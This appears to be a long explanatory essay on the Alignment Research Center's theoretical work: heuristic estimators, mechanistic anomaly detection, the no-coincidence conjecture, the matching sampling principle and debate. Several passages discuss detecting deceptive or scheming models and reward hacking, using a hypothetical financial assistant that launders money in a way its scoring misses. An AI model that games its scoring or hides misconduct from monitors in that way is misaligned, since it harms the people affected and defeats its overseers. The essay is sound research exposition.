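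The known candidate estimators fail in different ways. One takes the midpoint of the proven bounds. Let A and B be two bits, each 0 or 1, about which nobody can prove anything more. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so their sum is 1. The midpoint rule estimates each product as 1/2, so linearity would make the estimate of the sum 2. Eric Neyman later described an estimator for circuits that uses linear programming to satisfy both linearity and respect for proofs, but uninformative arguments change its estimates.

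No sensible way of updating can satisfy a seventh property, that every argument should bring the estimate closer to the truth. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the valid proof has moved the estimate further from the truth.

### Two gates with a shared input

A small circuit illustrates the idea. It takes three random input bits, z1, z2 and z3. Gate P outputs 1 if z1 and z2 are both 1, and gate Q outputs 1 if z2 and z3 are both 1. The problem is to estimate the probability that both gates output 1.

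1. **No arguments.** Each gate outputs 1 with probability 1/4. The estimator presumes that they are independent and returns 1/16.
2. **An argument that both gates read z2.** If z2 is 0, neither gate outputs 1. If z2 is 1, then P copies z1 and Q copies z3. The estimator has no reason to connect those two bits, so it gives them a probability of 1/4 of both being 1. Averaging the two cases gives 1/8, the correct answer.

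The second step still assumes independence, now between z1 and z3. If the circuit were part of a larger one in which z1 and z3 were always equal, adding the argument that they are equal could raise the estimate to 1/4.

Such errors grow as they pass through a circuit. Christiano and colleagues work through a small circuit whose last gate compares the outputs of two gates that share an input. Presuming independence everywhere gives a probability of 30/64 that the circuit outputs 1, but the true probability is 16/64.

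Deciding what to presume is harder when an estimator has partial information. Let z1 and z2 be independent fair bits, and let R be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Any two of z1, z2 and R are independent, so an estimator that knows only about pairs would put the chance that all three are 1 at 1/8. The true chance is 0. If R were instead 1 when z1 and z2 agreed, any two would still be independent, but the true chance would be 1/4. Christiano and colleagues consider this problem the largest difficulty in formalising heuristic arguments that does not arise for proofs.

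Their own best attempt, cumulant propagation, carries averages and correlations forward through a circuit one gate at a time. An argument can specify which correlations to track, and the method treats the rest as zero. The results are sometimes incoherent, such as a probability outside the range from 0 to 1 or a negative average for a squared quantity.

### One-sided arguments

Whoever supplies the arguments may want a particular answer. Suppose Y is the sum of 100 terms, each +1 or −1, and nothing favours either sign, so the estimate is 0. This happens to be exact, because 50 terms are positive and 50 are negative. Someone who knows the values then proves that 30 particular terms are positive. The estimate rises to 30, although every argument was true.

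An estimator that extrapolated from samples would do worse, because it would treat the 30 terms it was given as representative of the other 70 and return 100. Christiano and colleagues want estimators that make only the direct correction. A term that turns out 1 higher than expected adds 1 to the sum and doesn't affect the estimates of other terms. This limits the damage from selection but does not eliminate it.

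The estimator might be able to detect the selection, since 30 terms picked without looking would all be positive only about once in a billion times. But the right correction depends on how the arguer picked the terms.

| How the arguer chose the 30 terms | Best estimate of the sum |
| --- | --- |
| Picked them without looking | 30 |
| Searched in random order until 30 positive terms turned up | About 0 |
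| Examined all 100 and revealed every positive term | −40 |

The arguments are identical in all three cases, so an estimator would need a model of the arguer to detect selection and withstand it that way. An arguer who knew that model could exploit it.

Another defence is to let a second person respond, who could reveal 30 negative terms and bring the estimate back to 0. Revealing all 100 terms would settle the estimate. With 2^100 terms, nobody could reveal them all, and whoever revealed terms last could decide the estimate's sign. Christiano and colleagues accept that the selection of arguments can keep an estimator from reaching a reasonable answer in finite time.

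One stated requirement for the estimator G works like a security game. Let μ be the value that a good informal argument gives for some quantity X. There must be a formal version π of this argument such that G(X | Π) stays close to μ for every set of arguments Π that contains π. In the game, a defender submits π, the adversary adds any arguments it likes, and the adversary wins if the resulting estimate is far from μ.

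It can be hard to tell whether an adversary's argument is spurious or a discovery. Christiano and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing cases where a large revision would astonish experts. One is the number of twin primes below some limit. Another is whether any 256-bit input makes the hash function SHA-256 output all zeros, which has a probability of about 63% under the presumption of independence. Since an estimator could pass any fixed list of cases by storing the answers, they planned to keep a private set for testing. Outsiders could then compare estimators by their scores, but the answers would still come from mathematicians' judgement.

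Another approach is to grade the arguments. Suppose a circuit with ten input bits outputs 1 on all 1,024 possible inputs. If each output were a coin toss, the probability of this would be 2^−1,024. Checking every input proves the claim in 1,024 steps, but each step could have come out differently, so the result is as surprising as before. A short argument that the last gate ORs a wire with its own negation removes nearly all the surprise. Christiano and colleagues suggest scoring an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the fact, minus the explanation's length, though they think this exact formula is unreasonable because some steps are more surprising than others.

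ARC later developed the idea under the name surprise accounting. A list of 30 selected terms would score badly because every term counts against it. Christiano and colleagues conceded in 2024 that such a score would not stop selected arguments from misleading an estimator. The score would help people searching for good arguments to favor short explanations over partial calculations.

### Errors that an estimator could predict

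The 2024 paper looks for a further property that would exclude bad estimators. It starts from the law of iterated expectations, which requires your present estimate to equal the average of your possible future estimates. If you expected your estimate to rise, you should already have raised it. For example, if tomorrow's forecast will put the chance of rain at either 60% or 0%, and you think both are equally likely, your estimate today should be 30%.

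The corresponding property for estimators is **iterated estimation**. Whenever the arguments Π′ are part of a larger set Π,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the square-root example, the estimator returns 90.5 after the first proof. Its estimate of what it will return after the second proof, made without processing that proof, must also be 90.5. A companion property, error orthogonality, also covers errors that other estimates could reveal. If an estimator tended to be too low on Y whenever its estimate of X was high, adding a small multiple of the X estimate to the Y estimate would improve the Y estimate. Error orthogonality requires the estimator to have already made any such correction that it can predict.

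Neither property stops the arguer with 30 positive terms. Before seeing any values, the estimator can correctly predict that learning any particular 30 terms will not change its estimate on average. But the arguer chooses which terms to reveal after seeing their values. As in the encryption game, a guarantee for choices made in advance doesn't extend to choices made with more information.

Christiano and colleagues do not prove that a good estimator with these properties exists, and they find two problems with the properties. An estimator might satisfy iterated estimation merely by recognising expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and returning G(Y | Π′), without any real understanding. Also, even the simplest consequence of either property involves the estimator's own code, so the properties do little to help find that code.

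The theorems concern a possible substitute called accuracy, which is defined relative to a distribution over expressions Y and an easily computed quantity X. An estimator f is X-accurate if the average of (Y − f(Y))·X is zero, or equivalently, if adding a multiple of X to f cannot reduce its average squared error. When several arguments each supply an estimate, linear regression combines them into a single estimate that is accurate with respect to all of them. Two case studies show why accuracy is not enough.

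The first concerns the average product of n random variables that follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero. This average is a sum with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs, which gives three terms for four variables and about 650 million for twenty. An argument may compute part of the sum efficiently by exploiting some pattern in the pairings. To combine two such partial sums by regression, you need to know how many pairings they share. Christiano and colleagues prove that counting the shared pairings is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Their proof builds one set of pairings that represents every assignment of values to the formula's variables and another that represents every way of satisfying its clauses. They conjecture that no efficient method of any kind can combine such estimates exactly. Their approximate method can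 take exponential time when two arguments overlap almost completely.

In the second case study, regression is easy but can give impossible answers. The permanent of a square matrix is a sum of products, each of which takes one entry from every row and every column. We can estimate it from the row totals, the column totals or the total of the whole matrix, and regression combines all three estimates accurately. For a 3-by-3 matrix with a single 1 and eight zeros, the permanent is 0, and so are the row and column estimates. But the whole-matrix estimate is slightly positive, and regression subtracts a multiple of it, which gives a negative result even though a matrix without negative entries can't have a negative permanent. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the whole-matrix estimate avoids this, but the result is not accurate in the required sense.

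Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy was not an adequate substitute, partly because any choice of distribution seems arbitrary. They still thought that a good estimator, "if one exists", should follow some version of the principle, but had no version they were satisfied with.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

One intended use of such an estimator is **mechanistic anomaly detection**, which grew out of ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge. The aim is to detect when a model gets a good result in an unusual way. For example, a financial assistant might normally score well because it makes sound investments, but one day score well because it laundered money in a way the scoring system doesn't detect.

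With an estimator, Christiano and colleagues would proceed as follows.

1. Find arguments Π that explain why the model's average loss, its measured error, is low on the training inputs. Without arguments, G should treat the model like a network with random weights and estimate a high loss.
2. When a new input x\* arrives and the model's loss on it is low, compute G(loss on x\* | Π), using the same arguments.
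3. If this estimate is also low, the normal explanation covers the new case. If it is high, the model has done well for some other reason, and the monitor flags the input.

The selection of arguments can cause problems here too. If the arguments amounted to running the whole network on every input, they would predict a low loss for the money laundering as well, and the method would flag nothing. If they covered only the most common investments, it would flag harmless inputs. The method therefore needs a measure of explanation quality, and the search for Π must optimise that measure without exploiting its weaknesses.

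These steps rely on an estimator that nobody has found, and they don't establish that different reasons would produce different estimates. The ARC researcher who noted the lack of a well-defined conjecture, writing in a personal capacity in June 2026, added that nobody had "provided serious evidence" for the idea. He thought a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. But he could not begin to explain how it would work, and suspected that nobody else at ARC could either. Many of his colleagues remained optimistic, though they were concentrating on why models get low loss.

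Experimenters have used simpler definitions. For the detector that flagged Bob's hard questions, Mallen and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case lay from its centre. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many combinations of internal features and scoring rules. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks, and they judged the technique not yet ready for high-stakes use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions to measure whether a new input depends on the model's parameters in the same way as a trusted set of normal examples.

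Other researchers can run and improve these detectors, but they can't do the same with the 2024 formula. However, the detectors treat any departure from trusted examples as an anomaly, so they can flag unfamiliar inputs that are harmless, and they don't explain why the model does well on normal inputs. ARC's 2024 plan would have connected the two approaches by training a much richer statistical model of a network's internal activity and judging it by how well it explained the behaviour in question.

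### Is there a single best estimator?

Proof checkers give some reason to hope for a general standard, since mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a valid proof. But reasonable people can start from different assumptions when they make a best guess. Even the presumption of independence can give conflicting answers depending on where we apply it. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 2) and (−2, 1) has permanent −1, but its row totals give an estimate of −2.5 and its column totals give 1.5. The two estimates have opposite signs, and neither choice is obviously more natural.

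Christiano and colleagues raised this problem themselves in 2022 and wrote that it would be a serious obstacle if some conflicts had no plausible resolution. They had found a similar conflict between two estimates of the total weight of all the routes that visit every point of a network once. They combined the two by applying the presumption of independence again, but for some kinds of network the result was worse than the crudest estimate. They then noticed that both calculations failed whenever a random selection included the same link twice, and correcting for this usually made the combination better than either estimate alone.

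They also limit their goal. They think it very unlikely that a simple formalism could cover all reasoning under uncertainty, but they expect the part that works forwards from definitions, as a proof does, to follow more general principles. Their test with held-out cases would not have to produce a single winner, since two estimators that disagreed on obscure questions could both be useful if they agreed wherever good arguments exist.

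This reply makes the project more plausible, though the permanent is a case where a sensible way of combining arguments can violate a sensible standard of accuracy. Separately, the intended use might fail even with an ideal estimator. David Matolcsi points out that scheming models behave well and defect for the same underlying reason. His objection is about what should count as a different reason, which better estimates would not settle.

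ARC is confident largely because it believes that whenever a heuristic estimate fails badly, somebody could find a better argument that accounts for the failure. This general belief is almost impossible to refute, because such an argument may exist even if nobody has found it yet. The no-coincidence conjecture is a more specific claim that critics can try to refute.

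## The no-coincidence conjecture and the matching sampling principle

Mathematicians believe that the ten digits occur equally often in π, though nobody has proved it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers traces such beliefs to a general principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. If 3 made up 11% of the digits instead of 10%, there should be an explanation, and nobody has seen any sign of one. The explanation need not be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved statement about primes.

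The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s confidence in heuristic explanation depends on applying this **no-coincidence principle** to computations. A trained neural network makes far fewer errors than a random one, so something in its structure should explain why. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) states a formal version for one kind of circuit, so that skeptics have a specific claim to try to disprove.

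Any such version must define what counts as an outrageous coincidence. A ten-bit description can specify any one of 1,024 possible coincidences. If each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten will occur by chance, and those need no explanation. Jacob Hilton of ARC therefore hopes to weigh a coincidence's improbability against the length of its description, instead of relying on mathematical taste.

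### The conjecture

In a reversible circuit, every gate can run backwards, so different inputs give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n wires. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

The **computational no-coincidence conjecture** states that there is a polynomial-time verifier V that takes a circuit C and an advice string π as input and meets two conditions.

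1. For every C with property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such π exists.

ARC thinks the exact distribution of random circuits matters little if the circuits are deep enough, but it specifies one to be concrete. The circuit has n² layers of n gates. Each gate has three inputs and three outputs, the wires go to the gates at random in each layer, and each gate is equally likely to be any of the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits.

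With n = 10, a circuit has 30 wires and 1,000 gates. There are 2^20 inputs that end in ten zeros, or about a million. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of these has a chance of 1/1,024 of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so we expect about 1,024 such inputs. The probability that there are none is

(1 − 1/1,024)^1,048,576 ≈ e^(−1,024),

or about one in 10^445. For general n it is about e^(−2^n).

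This is the probability that a random circuit has the property by luck. Some circuits have it for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit always turns n zeros at the end into n ones. For larger n, such circuits are much more common than lucky ones. With n = 20, a random circuit has 8,000 gates, and any particular circuit comes up with probability at least e^(−161,000), whereas the estimate for luck is e^(−1,048,576). So anyone who finds a circuit with the property should suspect a structural reason for it. The conjecture is that a verifier can always recognize this reason when given the right advice. ARC thinks the advice probably never needs to be much longer than the circuit.

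ARC rejected two simpler versions of the conjecture. The first was about ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input. Random circuits don't behave like random functions, and under some natural distributions most deep circuits compute a constant. If they did behave like random functions, a verifier could reject nearly all of them by trying twenty inputs, without any advice. The second version used circuits with 2n inputs and n outputs that never output all zeros. Sampling doesn't work on these, but random circuits still tend to compute constants. A reversible circuit cannot compute a constant, and a verifier that tries random inputs needs about 2^n of them to find one that violates P (about 10^30 for n = 100).

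### A prover and a lenient verifier

We can read the conjecture as a game between the verifier's designer and a prover with unlimited computing power.

1. The designer publishes V.
2. In an honest round, an adversary picks any circuit that has property P. In a dishonest round, a challenger draws a circuit at random.
3. The prover studies V and the circuit, then supplies π.
4. The designer loses if there is an honest round in which no advice makes V accept, or if the prover can get V to accept more than 1% of random circuits.

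The prover chooses the advice after seeing the circuit, so the second condition covers a prover who selects true facts to mislead, which was the main threat to heuristic estimators. But this protection applies only to random circuits. On other circuits, V may accept advice for a property the circuit lacks.

Without this leniency, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. NP is the class of claims with short proofs, and coNP is the class of claims with short refutations. To see the connection, take any ordinary circuit D with n input bits and one output bit, and build a reversible circuit whose wires carry three n-bit strings, x, y and z. The new circuit changes nothing if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. An input with z all zeros keeps its zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs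 1. (ARC's footnote states this last step backwards, but its conclusion is correct.) A single input can refute the claim that D never outputs 1, but there may be no short proof when the claim is true. If V had to reject every circuit that lacks P, it would give short proofs for all claims in coNP.

Under the 99% rule, V can accept every circuit built this way without any information about D, because random circuits almost never have this form. ARC gives another example, in which the circuit leaves the first n wires unchanged and has no visible structure on the rest. With n = 10, such a circuit has only 1,024 distinct chances to violate P, each with probability 1/1,024, so about 37% of these circuits satisfy P. V must accept those, and the unchanged wires are the only visible reason to do so, which means V will presumably accept the other 63% too.

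Leniency also helps against obfuscation. Suppose V accepts whenever the advice is a program that quickly prints the circuit and is at least eight bits shorter than the circuit's standard description. Fewer than one circuit in 128 has such a short program, so V meets the second condition. If someone obfuscates a plainly structured circuit, the advice can consist of the original circuit, the obfuscator and the random bits it used. V reruns the obfuscation and accepts if the advice is short enough.

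This verifier does not check property P. The conjecture is therefore in doubt only for circuits that have the property but that no short, fast program can print. *refuting NCP*, a page of informal notes, takes the similar view that the principle should hold for roughly compressible systems for "dumb reasons" but not in general. ARC also thinks its conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for an unsatisfying reason.

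### What would settle it

Someone could prove the conjecture by publishing a verifier and showing that it meets both conditions. ARC expects that nobody can prove the first condition, because no argument could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. It thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. But ARC thinks someone could realistically find a particular verifier that very likely works.

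An unconditional refutation of the no-coincidence conjecture would prove that NP differs from coNP, which would also settle the famous question of whether P = NP. If NP = coNP, every circuit with property P has a short proof that it has the property, and a verifier that checks such proofs would meet both of the conjecture's conditions, provided that circuits with the property are rare. A critic could more plausibly refute the conjecture under a hardness assumption, as Christiano and colleagues did for the defendability of circuits.

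The order of the quantifiers also makes the conjecture hard to refute. A critic must show that for every possible verifier V, there is a circuit that has the property but for which V rejects all advice. If the critic exhibits a circuit and proves that it has the property, the proof is an explanation that a better verifier could accept. Eric Neyman of ARC points out that this applies only to constructive refutations, since a critic might show that such a circuit exists for every verifier without producing one. On Naor's scale, the conjecture is close to the knowledge-of-exponent assumption, which is formal but has no obvious test.

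Neyman reports that small reversible circuits with the property, generated by a method a reader suggested, had structure that made the property immediately evident. This is weak experimental support for the conjecture, because structure is hard to hide in a small circuit.

ARC says it might lose faith that neural networks can be explained, and change its research direction, if the conjecture turned out to be false for a substantive reason.

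### Work by other researchers

Glauber De Bona, an independent computer scientist, asked whether the 99% should refer only to random circuits that lack the property, since V is supposed to accept those that have it. Hilton replied that the two readings are equivalent if circuits with the property are a vanishing share of all random circuits, which he considers very likely. If they were not so rare, the property would be no coincidence and ARC would have to abandon the conjecture. De Bona then proved, in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, that under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions. An outsider therefore derived a new result from this definition within a short time. The search described earlier found no such case for the defendability game.

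In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for a neural network version of the conjecture. They first needed random networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, like those of a random function.

Each layer of a neural network changes the correlation between two inputs. In a very wide network with suitably scaled weights, the new correlation depends only on the old one and on the activation function, which each unit applies to its total input. Dunbar and Aaronson show that repeated layers drive the correlation to zero exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU, a popular activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, averages about 0.4. This constant is common to all inputs, so they become more alike. By the paper's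 formula, a correlation of 0.5 rises to 0.61 after one layer and 0.68 after two. If we subtract the average from ReLU's output, the correlation instead falls to 0.43 and then 0.36.

They propose replacing reversible circuits with networks of the second kind. The rare property is that no input in a given set makes every output negative. They take no position on whether this version is true. Their derivation ignores some of the smaller effects of finite width. For most activation functions, it also needs a width that grows exponentially with depth, so it applies to networks much wider than the ones used in practice.

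ARC's conjecture would be false even if each verifier missed only very rare circuits, because the first condition covers every circuit with the property. Dunbar and Aaronson therefore go too far when they write that its falsity would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and that we should expect them inside AI models. A proof of the conjecture would not help anyone explain a model either, because the conjecture covers only the existence of advice, not how to find it.

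### Two ways to count prime factors

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more practical goal, which it describes in *Competing with sampling*. Suppose developers have a program that classifies a model's outputs as catastrophic or not, and want to know how often a catastrophe will occur. Sampling is impractical if catastrophes are rare enough. For example, the program might report a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Somebody who understands this structure can estimate each probability with about a million samples and multiply them to get 10^−18. Sampling alone would need about 10^18 runs. ARC wants estimators that exploit structure in this way and do at least as well as sampling.

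In its average-case form, the **matching sampling principle** is the claim that for any architecture and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling on average over random instances. In a personal account from 2026, an ARC researcher illustrates "mechanistic" with the problem of estimating what fraction of the numbers up to 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. If each number scores +1 when its count is even and −1 when it is odd, the problem becomes estimating the average score.

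Suppose we check 1,000 random numbers and find 530 even counts and 470 odd ones, so the scores add up to 60.

| | Sampling | Mechanistic estimator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumption about unchecked numbers | They resemble the checked ones | Even and odd are equally likely, and the checked numbers reveal nothing about the others |
| Estimated average score | 60/1,000 = 0.06 | 60/2^30, or about 0.00000006 |
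| Estimated share with an even count | 53% | 50.000003% |

Both estimators may choose at random which numbers to check, and they differ only in what they infer about the rest. If even and odd counts are balanced, the mechanistic estimate is much better, because the 0.06 is sampling noise. But if the true share were 53%, the mechanistic estimate would remain near 50% until it had checked a large part of the range. The ARC researcher acknowledges that such an estimator could perform terribly. Mathematicians have proved the first assumption, but not the second, which would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. If such an assumption fails, ARC expects there to be an argument that explains why, and the estimator could receive that argument as advice.

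The advice can leave some of a circuit's behavior unexplained. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a simple calculation predicts 50%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The advice then specifies which bits matter, and the estimator runs all 1,024 cases. The 49% has no deeper explanation, so the estimator has to compute it. If it has time for only 512 cases, it will do only slightly better than sampling. This is why the principle is limited to matching sampling.

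### What the principle requires

The full statement in *Competing with sampling* also covers networks that are not random. The network has parameters θ and takes two inputs, a context c and an ordinary input x. For each θ there must be advice π, with length at most a constant multiple of the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε an estimator given θ, π and c satisfies three conditions.

1. It takes no longer than a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
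2. Its squared error in estimating the average output over x, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the output.
3. It is mechanistic.

The context prevents the advice from just giving the answer. The advice has to be fixed before the context is known and cannot give the answers for all possible contexts, so it must contain something more generally useful about the network.

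The first two conditions are exact, but averaging 1/ε² random samples meets both, at least in expectation, so only the third condition makes the principle nontrivial. ARC has not defined that condition, and the researcher admits that "we don't have a clear definition" of the word. ARC does extend the usual ban on extrapolating from a network's observed behaviour to any object derived from the network. The general principle still fails the test that two people watching the same play must agree on who won. Particular cases can be exact, since anyone can check whether an algorithm that draws no samples is more accurate than sampling with the same compute.

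Matching sampling is also a low standard for the rare catastrophes that motivate the work. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million and we take 1,000 samples. The expected squared error of sampling is about 10^−9, while always guessing zero gives a squared error of 10^−12, a thousand times smaller. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an introduction to the principle, makes the same point using a lock that opens on only one combination. Whenever an event's probability is below about one divided by the number of samples, an estimator can satisfy the second condition by always returning zero. ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling everywhere will far surpass it on highly structured networks, but this does not follow from the principle.

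### Random networks

ARC's best result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a particular network with random weights over normally distributed inputs, without running the network on any of them.

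Their method refines ARC's earlier cumulant propagation and applies it layer by layer. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to a maximum order K and uses them to estimate the network's average output. In a network of width n, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, so with K = 3, doubling the width cuts the error by a factor of eight.

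The algorithm needs two refinements, which ARC found only because it was trying to beat sampling. It has to take extra care with cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once, because different units in a wide random network are nearly uncorrelated, while a unit is fully correlated with itself. For odd K, it also has to track one number that summarises the cumulants of the next order. When Wu and colleagues removed these refinements, the error stopped falling as the width grew.

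Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² to reach the same error. The theorem assumes a fixed depth, polynomial activation functions, and an ε² no larger than about 1/n². They also tested the algorithms on ReLU networks of width 256, measuring compute in arithmetic operations.

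| Hidden layers | Error of the best versions, compared with sampling at equal cost |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | About 1,000 times lower |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | Higher once K reaches 4 |

The theorem implies that the algorithm would again outperform sampling on the eight-layer networks if they were wide enough. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling for very deep networks, or for narrow ones when the required error is very small.

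The method also did well on rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate the probability that a unit exceeds a high threshold, with compute equivalent to 5,695 samples. Its relative error was below 30% for probabilities of around one in 570,000, where sampling is worse than guessing zero. Estimating catastrophe risk would require this kind of performance, which goes beyond the principle.

The Alignment Research Center cautions in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that its algorithms often take longer than sampling on a real computer, because it has not seriously tried to optimise them for hardware. The estimates are differentiable, so Wu and colleagues also trained a small network to imitate a random one by minimising an estimated error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

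The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has found other random problems on which mechanistic estimators can compete with sampling. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers several, including the number of solutions of random logical formulas and the permanents of random matrices. ARC has also started a public contest with AIcrowd, which hosts machine-learning competitions, for better estimates of random multilayer perceptrons. A score determines the winner, whereas in ARC's latent knowledge contest judges had to decide whether an entry was promising.

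### From random networks to trained ones

These algorithms rely on the weights being random. Training can make a few high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that tracks only low-order cumulants would miss them. An adversary could also obfuscate the network, so ARC does not want to rely on the finished weights alone.

ARC's response is to give the estimator advice produced during training. *Competing with sampling* calls this version "train and explain". A training algorithm turns a string of random bits into a network. For each such algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that receives the same random bits, takes about as long, and produces the advice. The estimator then has to match sampling on average over both the random bits and the contexts. If explaining takes as long as training, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a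 catastrophe.

In the no-coincidence conjecture, the prover may lie, and the verifier has to withstand this on random circuits. In the matching sampling principle, the explaining algorithm belongs to the developers, and the estimator uses its advice without checking it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives an example of why checking can be impossible. Suppose training tries many random networks and keeps the one with the most unusual average output. The explaining algorithm has access to this process and can report that the network's average output is unusual, but it has no short proof. ARC considered requiring advice that the estimator can verify, but the estimator would then need extra time in proportion to the number of parameters, which is a factor of a billion for a network with a billion parameters.

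If this plan worked, it would answer one of the breaker's best objections in the latent knowledge game, that a model may use facts its overseers never learned. Whenever training added a fact to the model, the explaining algorithm would add it to the advice, so an estimate of catastrophe risk would reflect the fact even if no human knew it.

The advice might take the form of compression. Like an obfuscator, training starts from a description much shorter than its result. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, without training data, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and some random bits determine all its weights. However, recomputing the weights from these means repeating the training. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is considering a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but faster to run. ARC doubts the simplest version of this idea, because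 a model might begin by computing a one-way function of its own weights. The estimator might then need a compressed description of the function's output, which compressing the weights would not supply.

The closest ARC has come to handling a trained network is one with a single, very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. Here the advice lists coefficients that describe how the output depends on the inputs, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them alongside the weights. In 2025, ARC was still looking for an efficient way to sum the long series that turns these coefficients into an estimate. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that are still uninterpreted. In a 2026 account, the ARC researcher acknowledged that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem involving learned structure, and said that continued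 failure to find good toy examples "will be a huge red flag".

### Facts that have no explanation inside the model

David Matolcsi left the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2025 and became one of the best-informed critics of its plans. ARC recommends his three posts about them in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. In the post on finding explanations, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi calls the no-coincidence principle dubious but at least somewhat plausible. His main objection would apply even if the principle were true of mathematics.

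A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world that nothing in its weights explains. An explanation of the model has to accept that "Obama" follows "Barack" as a brute fact, which Matolcsi calls an empirical regularity. But if explanations may contain brute facts, one of them could be that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, and an explanation that accepted this would be useless against deceptive alignment. Matolcsi did not see how to decide which brute facts an explanation may accept.

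He also worried that the search might focus on the wrong explanations. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might exhaust its resources rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never used, and miss the deception. A commenter suggested copying whatever determines what ordinary training learns. Matolcsi answered that ordinary training favours simple models that predict well, which does not necessarily exclude scheming. The search would have to explain scheming reliably even when the explanation did not help account for the model's performance.

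In 2026 a researcher who had recently returned to ARC replied that its position had become bolder, and that ARC now expects to explain everything in a purely computational setting. For example, an estimator should be able to predict how much losing the queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning, and do so more accurately than playing out games would. The search also no longer requires choosing which questions to answer. A single piece of advice, about as long as the model's parameters, should help with typical questions about the model, and the estimator works out unstructured details as they come up.

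Brute facts would then be needed only for data from the outside world, where the researcher proposes to prefer simple ones. For example, it takes very few parameters to record that "Obama" follows "Barack". But the claim that this particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts about the data would not select it.

This is a good answer to where to draw the line, as long as the distinction between the model and its data holds. It also makes ARC's position easier to test, because an estimator's failure on a chess program can't be attributed to the outside world. But it replaces Matolcsi's problem with a larger one, as the researcher acknowledges, and the results on random networks are little evidence that ARC can solve it. Matolcsi had reported that people at ARC usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, which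 was higher than his own estimate. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's new executive director also calls the work an ambitious bet and plans to make it the main focus of the next six months.

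## Debate: an alignment game built on interactive proofs

In ARC's plan for trained networks, the advice comes from an algorithm that the developers control, so the estimator can use it without checking it. In debate, the explanations come from AI systems that may lie, so a second system with the opposite interest helps a person check them. Debate builds on **interactive proofs**, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it has no reason to believe.

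Suppose a friend claims two brands of cola taste different, and you can't tell them apart. You toss a coin to choose a brand, pour it in secret and ask which one it is, then repeat the test until you have done 20 rounds. A friend who can taste the difference always answers correctly, but a bluffer gets through all 20 rounds only about once in a million tries. An interactive proof must have the same two properties. **Completeness** means an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement. **Soundness** means no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, except with small probability.

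Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE this way. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. But his method needs the exact code of the computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the theorem is false when the computation can consult a black box, which answers questions without revealing how it works. Human judgement is a black box in this sense, and adding a second prover solves this problem.

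### Two debaters and a judge

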